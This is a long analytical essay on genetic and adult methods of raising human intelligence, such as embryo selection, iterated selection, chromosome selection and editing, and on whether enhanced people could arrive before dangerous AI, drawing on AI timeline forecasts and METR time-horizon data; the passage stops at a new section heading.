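Most hopes for much smarter people rest on genetics rather than brain implants. Thousands of gene variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Adding up these effects gives a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from someone's DNA. A laboratory can calculate the same score for an embryo a few days old.

People could use such a score to choose among embryos, eggs, sperm or chromosomes that already exist (selection) or to rewrite DNA (editing). So far parents can buy only the simplest kind of selection, choosing among the few embryos that a round of IVF produces.

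### Choosing the best embryo

An IVF clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Compared with choosing at random, picking the embryo with the highest score raises the child's expected IQ by:

expected gain = 15 × r × √½ × m

- 15 points is one SD of IQ in the general population.
- r is the correlation between the score and IQ, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. People whose score is one SD above average have IQs that are 15 × r points above average, on average.
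- √½, or about 0.71, allows for the fact that siblings vary less than strangers. The variance of the score (the square of its SD) is half as large among one couple's embryos as in the population, so the SD is √½ times as large.
- m is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, where n is the number of embryos.

For ten embryos, m is 1.54. If the correlation is 0.3, the gain is 15 × 0.3 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 5 points. The table also shows the gain for a correlation of 0.45, a recent estimate from a screening company.

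| Embryos | m | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.3 | 15.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 15.5 | 23.2 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain from selection. Going from 100 embryos to a million adds slightly less than going from one to 100, because the best embryo so far becomes harder to beat and is beaten by a smaller margin.

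### Why the real gain is usually lower

The formula should count only embryos that could lead to a birth. Some embryos do not survive freezing, others fail to implant, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. If the best embryo fails, the parents have to try the second best. If only four of the ten could become babies, the parents are in effect choosing among four, so m falls to 1.03 and the gain falls from 4.9 points to 3.3.

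The independent researcher Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using the best score available in 2016. In theory, choosing the best of ten embryos would have added about 3 points, but the modelled gains averaged 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. IVF patients typically start with only about five embryos.

Scores also predict less well within families than among strangers. Parents who carry variants linked to high IQ may also read to their children more or live near better schools, and some of a score's accuracy across different homes comes from these advantages. One couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing among them. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* makes the same point about disease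 scores, very few of which had been tested on siblings.

The gain also depends on ancestry, because most of the people in the underlying studies have European ancestors. A variant in the score is often a marker near the variant that has the effect, and the two occur together less reliably in other populations. One recent score was only about 66% as strong among African Americans. At that rate, a gain of 4.9 points for a European couple would be about 3.2 points for an African American couple.

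Finally, parents care about more than IQ. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight, discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If they reject that embryo because of its diabetes risk, for example, they give up some of the gain in intelligence.

### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

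In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published an influential estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that they assumed the genetic differences among siblings have a standard deviation (SD) of 7.5 points. The best of ten is expected to be 1.54 SDs above average, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points. This amounts to assuming a genetic score that explains half of all differences in IQ (a correlation of 0.71). The best scores at the time explained about 2%, which would have given a gain of 2.3 points, so their figure is better read as a limit than as a forecast.

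In the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom predicted that embryo selection alone would have significant but not drastic effects on society, and that the effects would be very large if researchers could also make eggs and sperm from stem cells. They estimated that choosing one embryo in ten would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten.

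Scores have improved greatly since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a study from Herasight, tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The score's correlation with test results was 0.41 when the researchers ignored family ties and 0.36 when they compared siblings. A smaller American sample gave a similar result.

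The UK Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results. Herasight's researchers corrected for this and estimated that the genetic score's correlation with underlying ability, within families, is about 0.45. The correction makes sense in principle, because parents care about a child's ability rather than luck on a test. With ten embryos, it raises the estimated gain from about 6 points to about 7, so the higher figure depends on how accurately the researchers measured the test's reliability.

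The company sells its score and did not publish the full method for calculating it. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for this reason, and the editor who accepted the paper acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the score's accuracy without the full method. In an independent study of twins, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found that prediction weakened more within families than Herasight reported. If a correlation of 0.4 among strangers falls to 0.25 among siblings, for example, the gain from choosing among ten embryos falls from 6.5 points to about 4.

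*How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of large-scale embryo editing, puts the gain from Heliospect's embryo screening at 3 to 7 IQ points. The formula gives similar numbers for parents with five to ten usable embryos, but many have fewer. Other companies put more emphasis on health. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Genomic Prediction ranks embryos by a general health score, and Herasight offers an index of expected healthy life.

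A geneticist's critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, simulates 100 families who each choose from ten embryos, with genetic effects that explain 14% of the differences in a trait. For IQ, these numbers imply an average gain of about 6 points, but siblings who grow up together often differ by more than 10. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the chosen child would be smarter than a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three, so parents who pay for the service could easily see no sign that it worked.

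No US federal law limits the traits that parents may select for. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved. Live Science (2026) published an opinion piece in February arguing that scoring embryos for desirable traits badly needs regulation.

### Laboratory-made eggs and repeated selection

In vitro gametogenesis means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells, such as stem cells made from a patient's skin. A couple could then have hundreds of embryos without a painful operation to collect eggs. Choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score out of 500 would gain about 10 IQ points if the score's correlation with IQ were 0.3, or about 15 points if it were 0.45.

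Repeating the process could do much more. Shulman described the idea in its current form in 2009, as *Iterated embryo selection* recounts. It has four steps:

1. Researchers create a number of embryos and choose the ones with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the cycle until the gains have added up, and then a woman carries one of the final embryos.

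A farmer has to wait for each generation of animals to grow up before breeding the next. Shulman and Bostrom thought a laboratory might turn stem cells into eggs and sperm in six months or less, so ten generations might take about five years.

TsviBT estimates that a related method, which would make stem cells divide directly into cells with half the usual number of chromosomes, could raise a polygenic score for IQ by more than 10 SD for very roughly $100,000. The expected gain in IQ itself is smaller because the score predicts IQ imperfectly. If the correlation is one third, a 10 SD rise in the score gives an expected gain of about 3.3 SD, or 50 IQ points.

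Nobody has made human eggs or sperm in a laboratory that could produce a healthy baby. Researchers have bred healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs and sperm, but only with the help of tissue from other mice. Two steps are still missing in humans, according to TsviBT's survey of the field, *Methods for strong human germline engineering*.

One missing step is meiosis, the division that shuffles a cell's chromosomes and leaves each egg or sperm with half of them. In a 2024 experiment, researchers got more than 15% of human stem cells to start meiosis, but perhaps only one in a thousand reached an advanced stage of its first phase.

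The other missing step is to give the cell the right chemical marks on and around its DNA, which control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different marks at several dozen sites, and an embryo needs both sets to develop normally. TsviBT considers getting these marks right the main obstacle to all the stronger genetic methods, more than the accuracy of the scores.

Getting the chemical marks on the DNA right is also the main safety problem. An embryo with badly wrong marks will probably die early, but one with nearly correct marks might become a seriously ill child. Cells also pick up mutations as they multiply in the laboratory, and many stem cell lines already carry mutations linked to cancer. Researchers could read each cell's DNA and discard the damaged cells. They would need to know much more about normal chemical marks before they could check those too. TsviBT wants a research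 centre to test the methods in monkeys.

Repeated selection would also have a drawback for parents. Laboratories might need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would share less DNA with the couple raising them and more with other children from the same programme.

British law does not allow clinics to use laboratory-made eggs or sperm to start a pregnancy. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have to approve a trial of either. Since 2015, the annual budget law has barred the agency from considering any application that involves embryos with deliberate, heritable genetic changes. It is unclear whether this ban covers embryos whose DNA was selected but not edited.

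### Choosing chromosomes

An embryo with an excellent chromosome 1 may have a poor chromosome 2, and anyone selecting whole embryos has to accept both. Picking each chromosome separately would make it possible to combine the best available copy of each.

Choosing each chromosome pair separately raises the score much more than choosing among whole embryos. If 23 pairs of chromosomes contribute equally and independently to the score, each pair has an SD that is 1/√23 of the whole embryo's. Choosing the best of ten for every pair then gives 23 × 1/√23 = √23 ≈ 4.8 times the gain of choosing the best of ten whole embryos, so a gain of 4.9 points becomes about 23. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* gives a figure of more than 6 SD on the score for one couple, which is about 27 points with a correlation of 0.3 and 36 with a correlation of 0.4.

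This method might avoid the problem of chemical marks, because chromosomes taken from sperm, eggs or early embryos would already have the right ones. But nobody has assembled a chosen set of human chromosomes in one cell and shown that the cell can develop. Chromosomes are too small to move easily with existing tools, sorting machines would probably break them, and the DNA in sperm is so tightly packed that it is hard to get at. Reading the DNA of a single sperm also destroys the sperm, so researchers would need another way to tell which sperm had the chromosomes they wanted.

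A broken, missing or extra chromosome could be disastrous. An extra copy of chromosome 21, one of the smallest, causes Down's syndrome, and extra copies of most others kill the embryo. Laboratories can already detect such errors by testing a few cells from an embryo, though those cells do not always represent the rest.

The American budget provision would probably block this method too. The FDA has applied the provision to a procedure that moves a whole nucleus from one egg to another to prevent inherited disease, even though this does not change the DNA in the nucleus.

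### Editing many variants

Gene editors such as CRISPR find a particular stretch of DNA and cut or chemically change it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a court sent him to prison. The edits did not produce the variant he was trying to copy, and they may not have been the same in all of the twins' cells.

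Editing for intelligence would require many more changes. Suppose that 10,000 variants with equal effects account for half the variation in IQ, and that the helpful and unhelpful versions of each are equally common. Each helpful copy then adds about 0.15 points, so an editor would have to replace 100 unhelpful copies to gain 15 points. In reality, some variants have larger effects than others, and an editor who started with those would need fewer changes.

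However, polygenic scores are better suited to selection than to editing. A marker that sits near a helpful variant is useful for choosing between embryos, because an embryo that inherits one usually inherits the other, but editing the marker would not raise intelligence. If only one in five of the 100 edits changed a variant that affects intelligence, the gain would be 3 points instead of 15, and the child would still bear the risk of all 100.

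These risks include cuts in the wrong place and new combinations of neighbouring variants that have never occurred together in a person. Selection mostly avoids the second risk because it uses long stretches of DNA that living people already carry. Editing stem cells over many rounds would let researchers discard damaged cells. In an example from TsviBT's survey, each two-week round makes 20 edits, so several hundred edits would take more than half a year. By then the cells would probably have lost some of the chemical marks that an embryo needs.

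No one has safely made hundreds of edits in a human embryo and produced a child from it. Companies are working on much smaller changes. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin Genomics, a New York company that wants to repair disease-causing genes in embryos, was testing its technology on cells. Such companies could still help enhancement indirectly, because anyone who wanted to make hundreds of edits would first have to learn to make one safely.

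Britain, China and many other countries prohibit clinics from implanting edited embryos, and in the United States a budget provision prevents any legal trial.

### Why the effects may stop adding up

All these estimates assume that each helpful variant adds the same amount no matter how many others a person has. This assumption gives absurd results at the extreme. In the example with 10,000 variants, an average person has 10,000 helpful copies out of a possible 20,000. Replacing the other 10,000 with helpful copies would add 10,000 × 0.15 = 1,500 points, for an IQ of 1,600. Nobody knows what an IQ that high would mean, and a human body almost certainly could not support it.

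The assumption that genetic effects add up works well within the normal range. One commenter on *SRG 4* objected that a gene's effect depends on a person's other genes. Another replied that simple addition still explains most heritable differences. Both can be right, because people near the average have a mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants, so unusual combinations rarely matter. But a person with nearly all the helpful variants would have thousands of combinations that researchers have never seen.

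For instance, many of the genetic variants that raise IQ might do so by making the brain slightly larger. A few of them might help, but hundreds together might produce a head too large for a safe birth. Other variants might make brain cells more active, which could help up to a point and cause seizures beyond it. Both examples are guesses, but many biological traits work best at an intermediate level.

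The tests used to build genetic scores are another weakness. The harder a laboratory selects on a score trained on 13 short questions, the more it favours variants that help specifically with short tests. Those variants might do little to help someone solve a problem over ten years.

Turkey breeders pushed weight far beyond its original range over many generations, and in each generation they could see which birds were healthy and breed from those. In repeated embryo selection, nobody grows up between the first round and the last, so ten rounds would amount to a single leap. To make the process gradual, researchers would have to stop after a round or two, wait for the children to grow up, and measure them before going further.

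TsviBT accepts that IQ has a ceiling and that nobody knows where it is. The estimates are most reliable for small gains, where many people with similar genes already exist, and least reliable for gains that would make someone smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

### Methods for adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults could choose the risk for themselves. But the available methods do very little to raise intelligence. Stimulants mainly help people stay awake and concentrate. Brain training mostly makes people better at the exercises they practise. Studies of electrical and magnetic stimulation have given mixed results, and none has produced a large, lasting rise in general intelligence.

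Bostrom thought drugs were probably not very promising. Gwern told the organisers of the reading group behind *SRG 4* that creatine, a cheap food supplement, might plausibly give normal people an extra 3 IQ points, but this was a guess. TsviBT rejects drugs, brain training and better sleep as ways to produce exceptional thinkers, usually calling them just "weaksauce". TsviBT also suspects that magnetic stimulation of the brain might at best remove some obstacles to thinking, without raising anyone's peak ability.

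One reason for pessimism is Algernon's law, named after a fictional laboratory mouse whose enhanced intelligence does not last. It holds that if a simple change to the brain would make people smarter without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. So a drug that raises intelligence should either have a drawback or do something that evolution could not. Some drawbacks may no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy would have been a serious disadvantage during a famine, but today most people could eat more.

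Removing harm is easier than improving a healthy brain. According to commenters on *SRG 4*, treating iodine deficiency seems to raise IQ by 3 or 4 points on average, and falling exposure to lead may have added about 5 points to the IQ of American teenagers between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Both mainly help while the brain is developing. In the near future, they would do much more good than embryo selection because they reach so many children, but they do not produce people beyond the present range of human intelligence.

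The most ambitious proposal is to edit the genes in an adult's brain cells, though no one has yet raised a person's intelligence this way. TsviBT puts the ceiling at 2 to 3 SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and calls even that optimistic. Viruses or tiny particles would have to carry the editor into billions of cells throughout the brain, and many cells would receive no edits. Some of the genes act in childhood and are no longer active in adults. The editors could also damage DNA, and doctors could not discard the damaged cells and start again, as a laboratory can with cells in a dish.

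Other ideas are even less developed. TsviBT suggests looking for signalling molecules that would restore to adults a child's ability to learn, or transplanting more than 100 million new neurons. The transplant would add only about 0.1% to the brain's neurons but would still require risky surgery, and nobody knows whether the new cells would connect usefully.

TsviBT expects adult methods to take decades unless someone pays for a very large research effort, for three main reasons:

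- There is little data. Geneticists can learn from millions of people who already carry different variants, but a researcher who treats one volunteer and waits a year has one result. The volunteer may also score higher the second time just from having practised the test.
- Trials are expensive, and researchers have to run many of them one after another. Each may take months or years, and its result determines what to try next. Animals can show whether a treatment is safe, but they give little idea of whether it would make a person better at philosophy.
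- Adult brains are less flexible. They have lost many of the connections they had in childhood, and the processes that help a growing brain adjust to unusual genes have largely stopped.

The point about flexibility is a good reason to expect smaller gains in adults, but the point about data is weaker. Data from existing people can show which variants go with an IQ of 145, but not whether a child with an unprecedented combination of them would reach 205. Researchers would have to wait for the child to grow up to find out, which takes longer than any adult trial. TsviBT admits that this judgement about adult methods could easily be wrong.

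### How the gains compare with the three grades

The table gives rough gains for someone who would otherwise have been average. All but the first and last rows describe methods that nobody has made work in humans.

| Method | Possible gain in IQ points | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among 5 to 10 embryos | 2 to 7 | Few embryos per couple |
| Selection among 500 embryos | 10 to 15 | Making eggs from stem cells |
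| Chromosome selection | 23 to 36 | Moving chromosomes intact |
| Repeated selection | 50 or more | Meiosis and chemical marks |
| 100 edits in an embryo | 3 to 15 | Finding the right variants and editing them safely |
| Adult brain editing | 45 at the very most | Reaching enough brain cells |
| Drugs and training | 0 to 3 | No known method with a large effect |

Embryo selection belongs to the lowest grade of enhancement, which raises people within the human range. About 100,000 children a year are born through IVF in the United States. On the usual bell curve, about 3 of them should have an IQ of 160 or more. If embryo selection raised the IQ of all 100,000 by 5 points, that number would rise to about 12. The 9 or so extra children would be a tiny addition to the roughly 4,000 born worldwide each year with an IQ that high.

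Repeated selection could reach the second grade, which means many more people at the present top. If it raised the average IQ of 10,000 children from 100 to 150, and the SD remained 15, about 2,500 of them would reach 160, about 40 would reach 190, and perhaps one would reach 205. Only about eight people alive today should be at 190 or above. This projection assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up.

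The third grade, intelligence beyond that of anyone who has lived, would require still more. If a genetic score has a correlation of one third with IQ, a laboratory would have to raise it by 21 SD to bring the average child to TsviBT's target of 205. That is about twice TsviBT's own estimate. A more accurate score or exceptionally able donors would reduce the selection required. An effective treatment for adults could start with people who are already brilliant, but no known treatment gives a large gain.

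## Whether enhanced people would arrive in time

A child conceived today using any genetic method will still be at primary school in the mid-2030s and is unlikely to do research on AI safety before about 2050. Enhancement can therefore help with AI only if dangerous AI does not arrive for at least a generation, either because it is hard to build or because governments stop people from building it.

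### Adding up the delay

Clinics already sell embryo selection, but the stronger methods may need many years of development. IVF and pregnancy take about a year, and the child then needs 20 to 25 years to grow up, learn a subject and begin research. With embryo selection the total is 21 to 26 years, so the first of these researchers would start work between about 2048 and 2053. But embryo selection adds only a few IQ points. If repeated selection took ten years to develop, the much smarter people it might produce would start between about 2058 and 2063.

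Extremely able children might start contributing a few years sooner, since some prodigies do original mathematics in their teens. But TsviBT mainly wants enhanced people to solve philosophical problems, and philosophers rarely do their best work that young.

The caution that makes gradual enhancement attractive also lengthens the delay, so enhanced people are more likely to arrive too late. If researchers wait for one enhanced generation to grow up before going further, two steps take about 50 years.

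A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. TsviBT would probably drop genetics to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but no such programme exists. Without one, a method for adults would probably take decades too.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress in time horizons. It estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to show how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this describes how hard the task is, not how long the AI spends on it. AIs usually finish several times faster than people.

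*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, the longest horizon would reach 2,700 hours, more than a working year, by late 2028. It would match the length of a forty-year career by the middle of 2030, when a child conceived today would be two years old.

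There are two reasons not to take this projection literally. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The human completion times also come from people new to the task, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do an experienced employee's work for a day.

The measurements are also rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But an error of that size shifts the projection by only about four months, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks that take 2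 minutes, so some of the early growth in time horizons was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds a roughly equal amount of difficulty.

A more serious problem is that AI does much worse on real work than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on the chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The estimated length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate was 33 times the real length at OpenAI and 41 times the real length at Google. The real lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

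If this gap stayed the same size, it would delay real work by only about a year and a half, because about five doublings would close it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

Going from 16 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings. That would take about four years if real horizons doubled every 3.6 months, 13 years if they doubled every year, and 26 if they doubled every two years. If an AI that can do a year's research unaided is dangerous, a child conceived today would start work before such an AI arrived only if real progress were almost seven times slower than METR's trend.

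AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

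### Forecasts and their record

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

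Combining the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so children conceived today would have a 60% chance of reaching working age before AGI arrives.

At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to replace all its human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

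Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In October 2026, Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

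The institute's panel made a similar mistake in its own survey. The median expert predicted that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Forecasters have also sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* described an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Lifland and Kokotajlo both pushed back their own forecast dates for AGI during 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026.

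People can also correct a good forecast too soon. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, this seemed much too conservative, as Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original guess, although METR has changed its tasks.

An 18-month track record is weak evidence about dates 25 years away, and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. But the experts gave their dates before this autumn's results. Their definition of AGI is also a demanding one for safety purposes. An AI might be able to design its own successors before it can outperform good teachers and lawyers at a reasonable price, so dangerous AI could arrive well before the panel agrees that AGI exists.

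### The chance that AI does not come first

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If dangerous AI has a constant hazard rate of h per year, the chance that it has not arrived after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 5% a year, for example, the chance that it has not arrived after 25 years is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

| Chance of dangerous AI each year | Even odds that it arrives within | Not arrived after 25 years | After 35 years | After 50 years |
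|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| 5% | 14 years | 28% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 7 years | 7% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.001% |

Embryo selection involves a delay of about 25 years. A delay of 35 years allows a decade to develop a stronger method, and 50 years allows for two cautious steps. The experts' forecasts imply a rate of about 2% a year until 2050, while those of Lifland and colleagues imply a rate far above 20% for the next year or so.

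If a halt cut the rate to 1%, enhanced people would have a good chance of arriving in time even after two steps. This assumes that governments could maintain the halt and would start it soon. If the rate is 10% for five years before a halt cuts it to 1%, the chance of getting through 25 years without dangerous AI falls from 78% to 48%. If the rate before the halt is 20%, the chance falls to 27%.

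### The value of arriving sooner

TsviBT accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argues that it is still worth speeding up. Suppose enhanced people would remove the danger in year 50, and extra effort now could bring this forward to year 40. The effort saves the world if AI would otherwise have arrived between those dates. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the probability of this is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. With a 10% chance each year, it is still about 1%, and TsviBT considers removing even one percentage point of extinction risk very valuable.

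TsviBT adds that if the risk of somebody building dangerous AI is the same every year, getting the solution a year sooner helps as much as making a complete halt last a year longer. Either one removes a year of that risk.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that enhanced people are certain to remove the danger. If they have only a one-in-four chance, the benefit is a quarter as large.

| Chance of dangerous AI each year | Benefit if success is certain | Benefit if the chance of success is 1 in 4 |
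|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2% | 8.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 5.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 0.01 points | 0.003 points |

The calculation also assumes that AI built without enhanced people's help would always be catastrophic. If ordinary researchers had an even chance of making it safe, the benefit would halve again, to about 0.6 points at a hazard rate of 5%. That is still a large benefit for eight billion people, but only a project that actually gained ten years would achieve it.

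The benefit is greatest when the hazard rate is about 2%. At much higher rates, AI almost always arrives before year 40, and at much lower rates, it probably does not arrive by year 50. A halt that cut the rate from 10% to 1% would make faster enhancement about six times as valuable.

A constant hazard rate is a doubtful assumption when AI helps to build better AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.) If the hazard rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each year instead of staying there, the chance that AI has not arrived after 25 years falls from 28% to 0.9%. The benefit of having a solution in year 40 instead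 of year 50 falls from 5 percentage points to less than a thousandth of a point.

However, nobody knows the right hazard rate, and this uncertainty helps TsviBT's argument. Suppose there is an even chance that present methods are enough to produce dangerous AI, which makes the rate 30% a year, or that developers still lack some basic idea, which makes it 2%. The average for the first year is 16%. A constant 16% rate would leave about a 1% chance of no dangerous AI after 25 years. With the two possibilities, the chance is 30%, almost all of it from the case where an idea is missing. Bringing the solution forward from year 50 to year 40 then raises the chance that it arrives before dangerous AI by about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 at a constant 16%.

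So even someone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon can see value in faster enhancement if they also see a fair chance that AI will take several decades.

### Does AI still lack a basic idea?

TsviBT thinks there is a substantial chance that enhanced people would arrive in time, and sees no good reason to be more than 80% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. Humans can learn from far fewer examples than AI, and TsviBT thinks they are also much better at forming useful new concepts. Einstein's idea that gravity is a curvature of space and time, for example, let physicists ask questions they could not have stated before.

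TsviBT argues that AI has improved so quickly mostly by copying. People worked out how to write programs, prove theorems and diagnose diseases, and developers trained AI on the results. An AI can therefore have a great deal of knowledge without much of the ability that produced it. If so, rapid progress on tasks that people already know how to do is weak evidence that AI will soon do tasks that people don't yet know how to do. TsviBT also expects AI to help little with the most important AI research, because a shortage of programmers isn't holding that research back.

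Results since TsviBT wrote count against the strongest form of this view. Todd recounts that OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. It had no human solutions to copy. Todd had made a similar mistake by expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem of this kind until about 2054. METR's estimate for Anthropic also suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research as a whole, not just the programming.

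A proof is easy to check, and developers can train AI by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR has tried to test such work directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, which is close to the work that TsviBT wants enhanced people to do. But AI is improving even at such work. METR now rates the best test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

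The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI has weaker judgement where nobody can easily check the answer, but no longer the broader claim that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out. Weaker judgement of this kind might not prevent a catastrophe, since an AI could be poor at philosophy and still break into computers, design weapons or improve its own training.

If the chance that a basic idea is missing falls from 50% to 10% because of these results, the chance that there is still no dangerous AI after 25 years falls from 30% to about 6%. Bringing the solution forward by ten years is then worth about 0.8 percentage points, without allowing for failure.

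### A neglected hedge

Even a small chance that enhanced people would arrive in time can justify some spending on enhancement. TsviBT asks whether people would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up enhancement. If everyone agrees that safety research matters more and each person separately chooses it, the result can be a mistake because nobody works on anything else.

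Suppose that the good each new person does in a field is inversely proportional to the number of people already there. The third person in a small field then does as much good as the 3,000th in a large one, even if the small field is only a thousandth as promising. For the 30th person to do as much good, the small field would have to be a hundredth as promising. Diminishing returns are therefore a good argument for a small enhancement programme, but a much weaker one for making enhancement a main response to AI.

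It also assumes that the first few people can achieve something. One critic of TsviBT's proposal called the research complex, expensive and slow, and saw no obvious project for a donor to fund. Laboratory-made eggs may need a large team and years of animal experiments before they are useful. If so, a third person working alone would achieve very little. But fertility researchers already work on many of the same problems, so a small group could concentrate on the steps they neglect.

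Riccardo Zucco, who would rather build an aligned AI first, found TsviBT's point about year 40 and year 50 only partly convincing, because it still depends on AI developing slowly. Zucco would fund enhancement as a "secondary strategy", a hedge against uncertainty about the future. A hedge can be worth funding even if it will probably never help, but people still need a plan for the more likely case. If dangerous AI is a few years away, that plan has to involve people who are already adults.

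TsviBT replies that if AI is only five years away and alignment is very difficult, almost nothing will work, so people should put more of their effort into futures where they have time to succeed. This is reasonable if nothing can change when AI arrives. But a campaign to halt AI development, which TsviBT also considers a top priority, could delay AI's arrival for a long time.

A halt is also the best reason to start enhancement research early. Suppose that a halt lasts from 2030 to 2065 and that the research takes 33 years to produce the first enhanced scientists. Starting the research in 2027 would give those scientists five years to work on alignment before the halt ends, while starting it in 2030 would give them only two.

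## Whether enhanced people would be safer than AI

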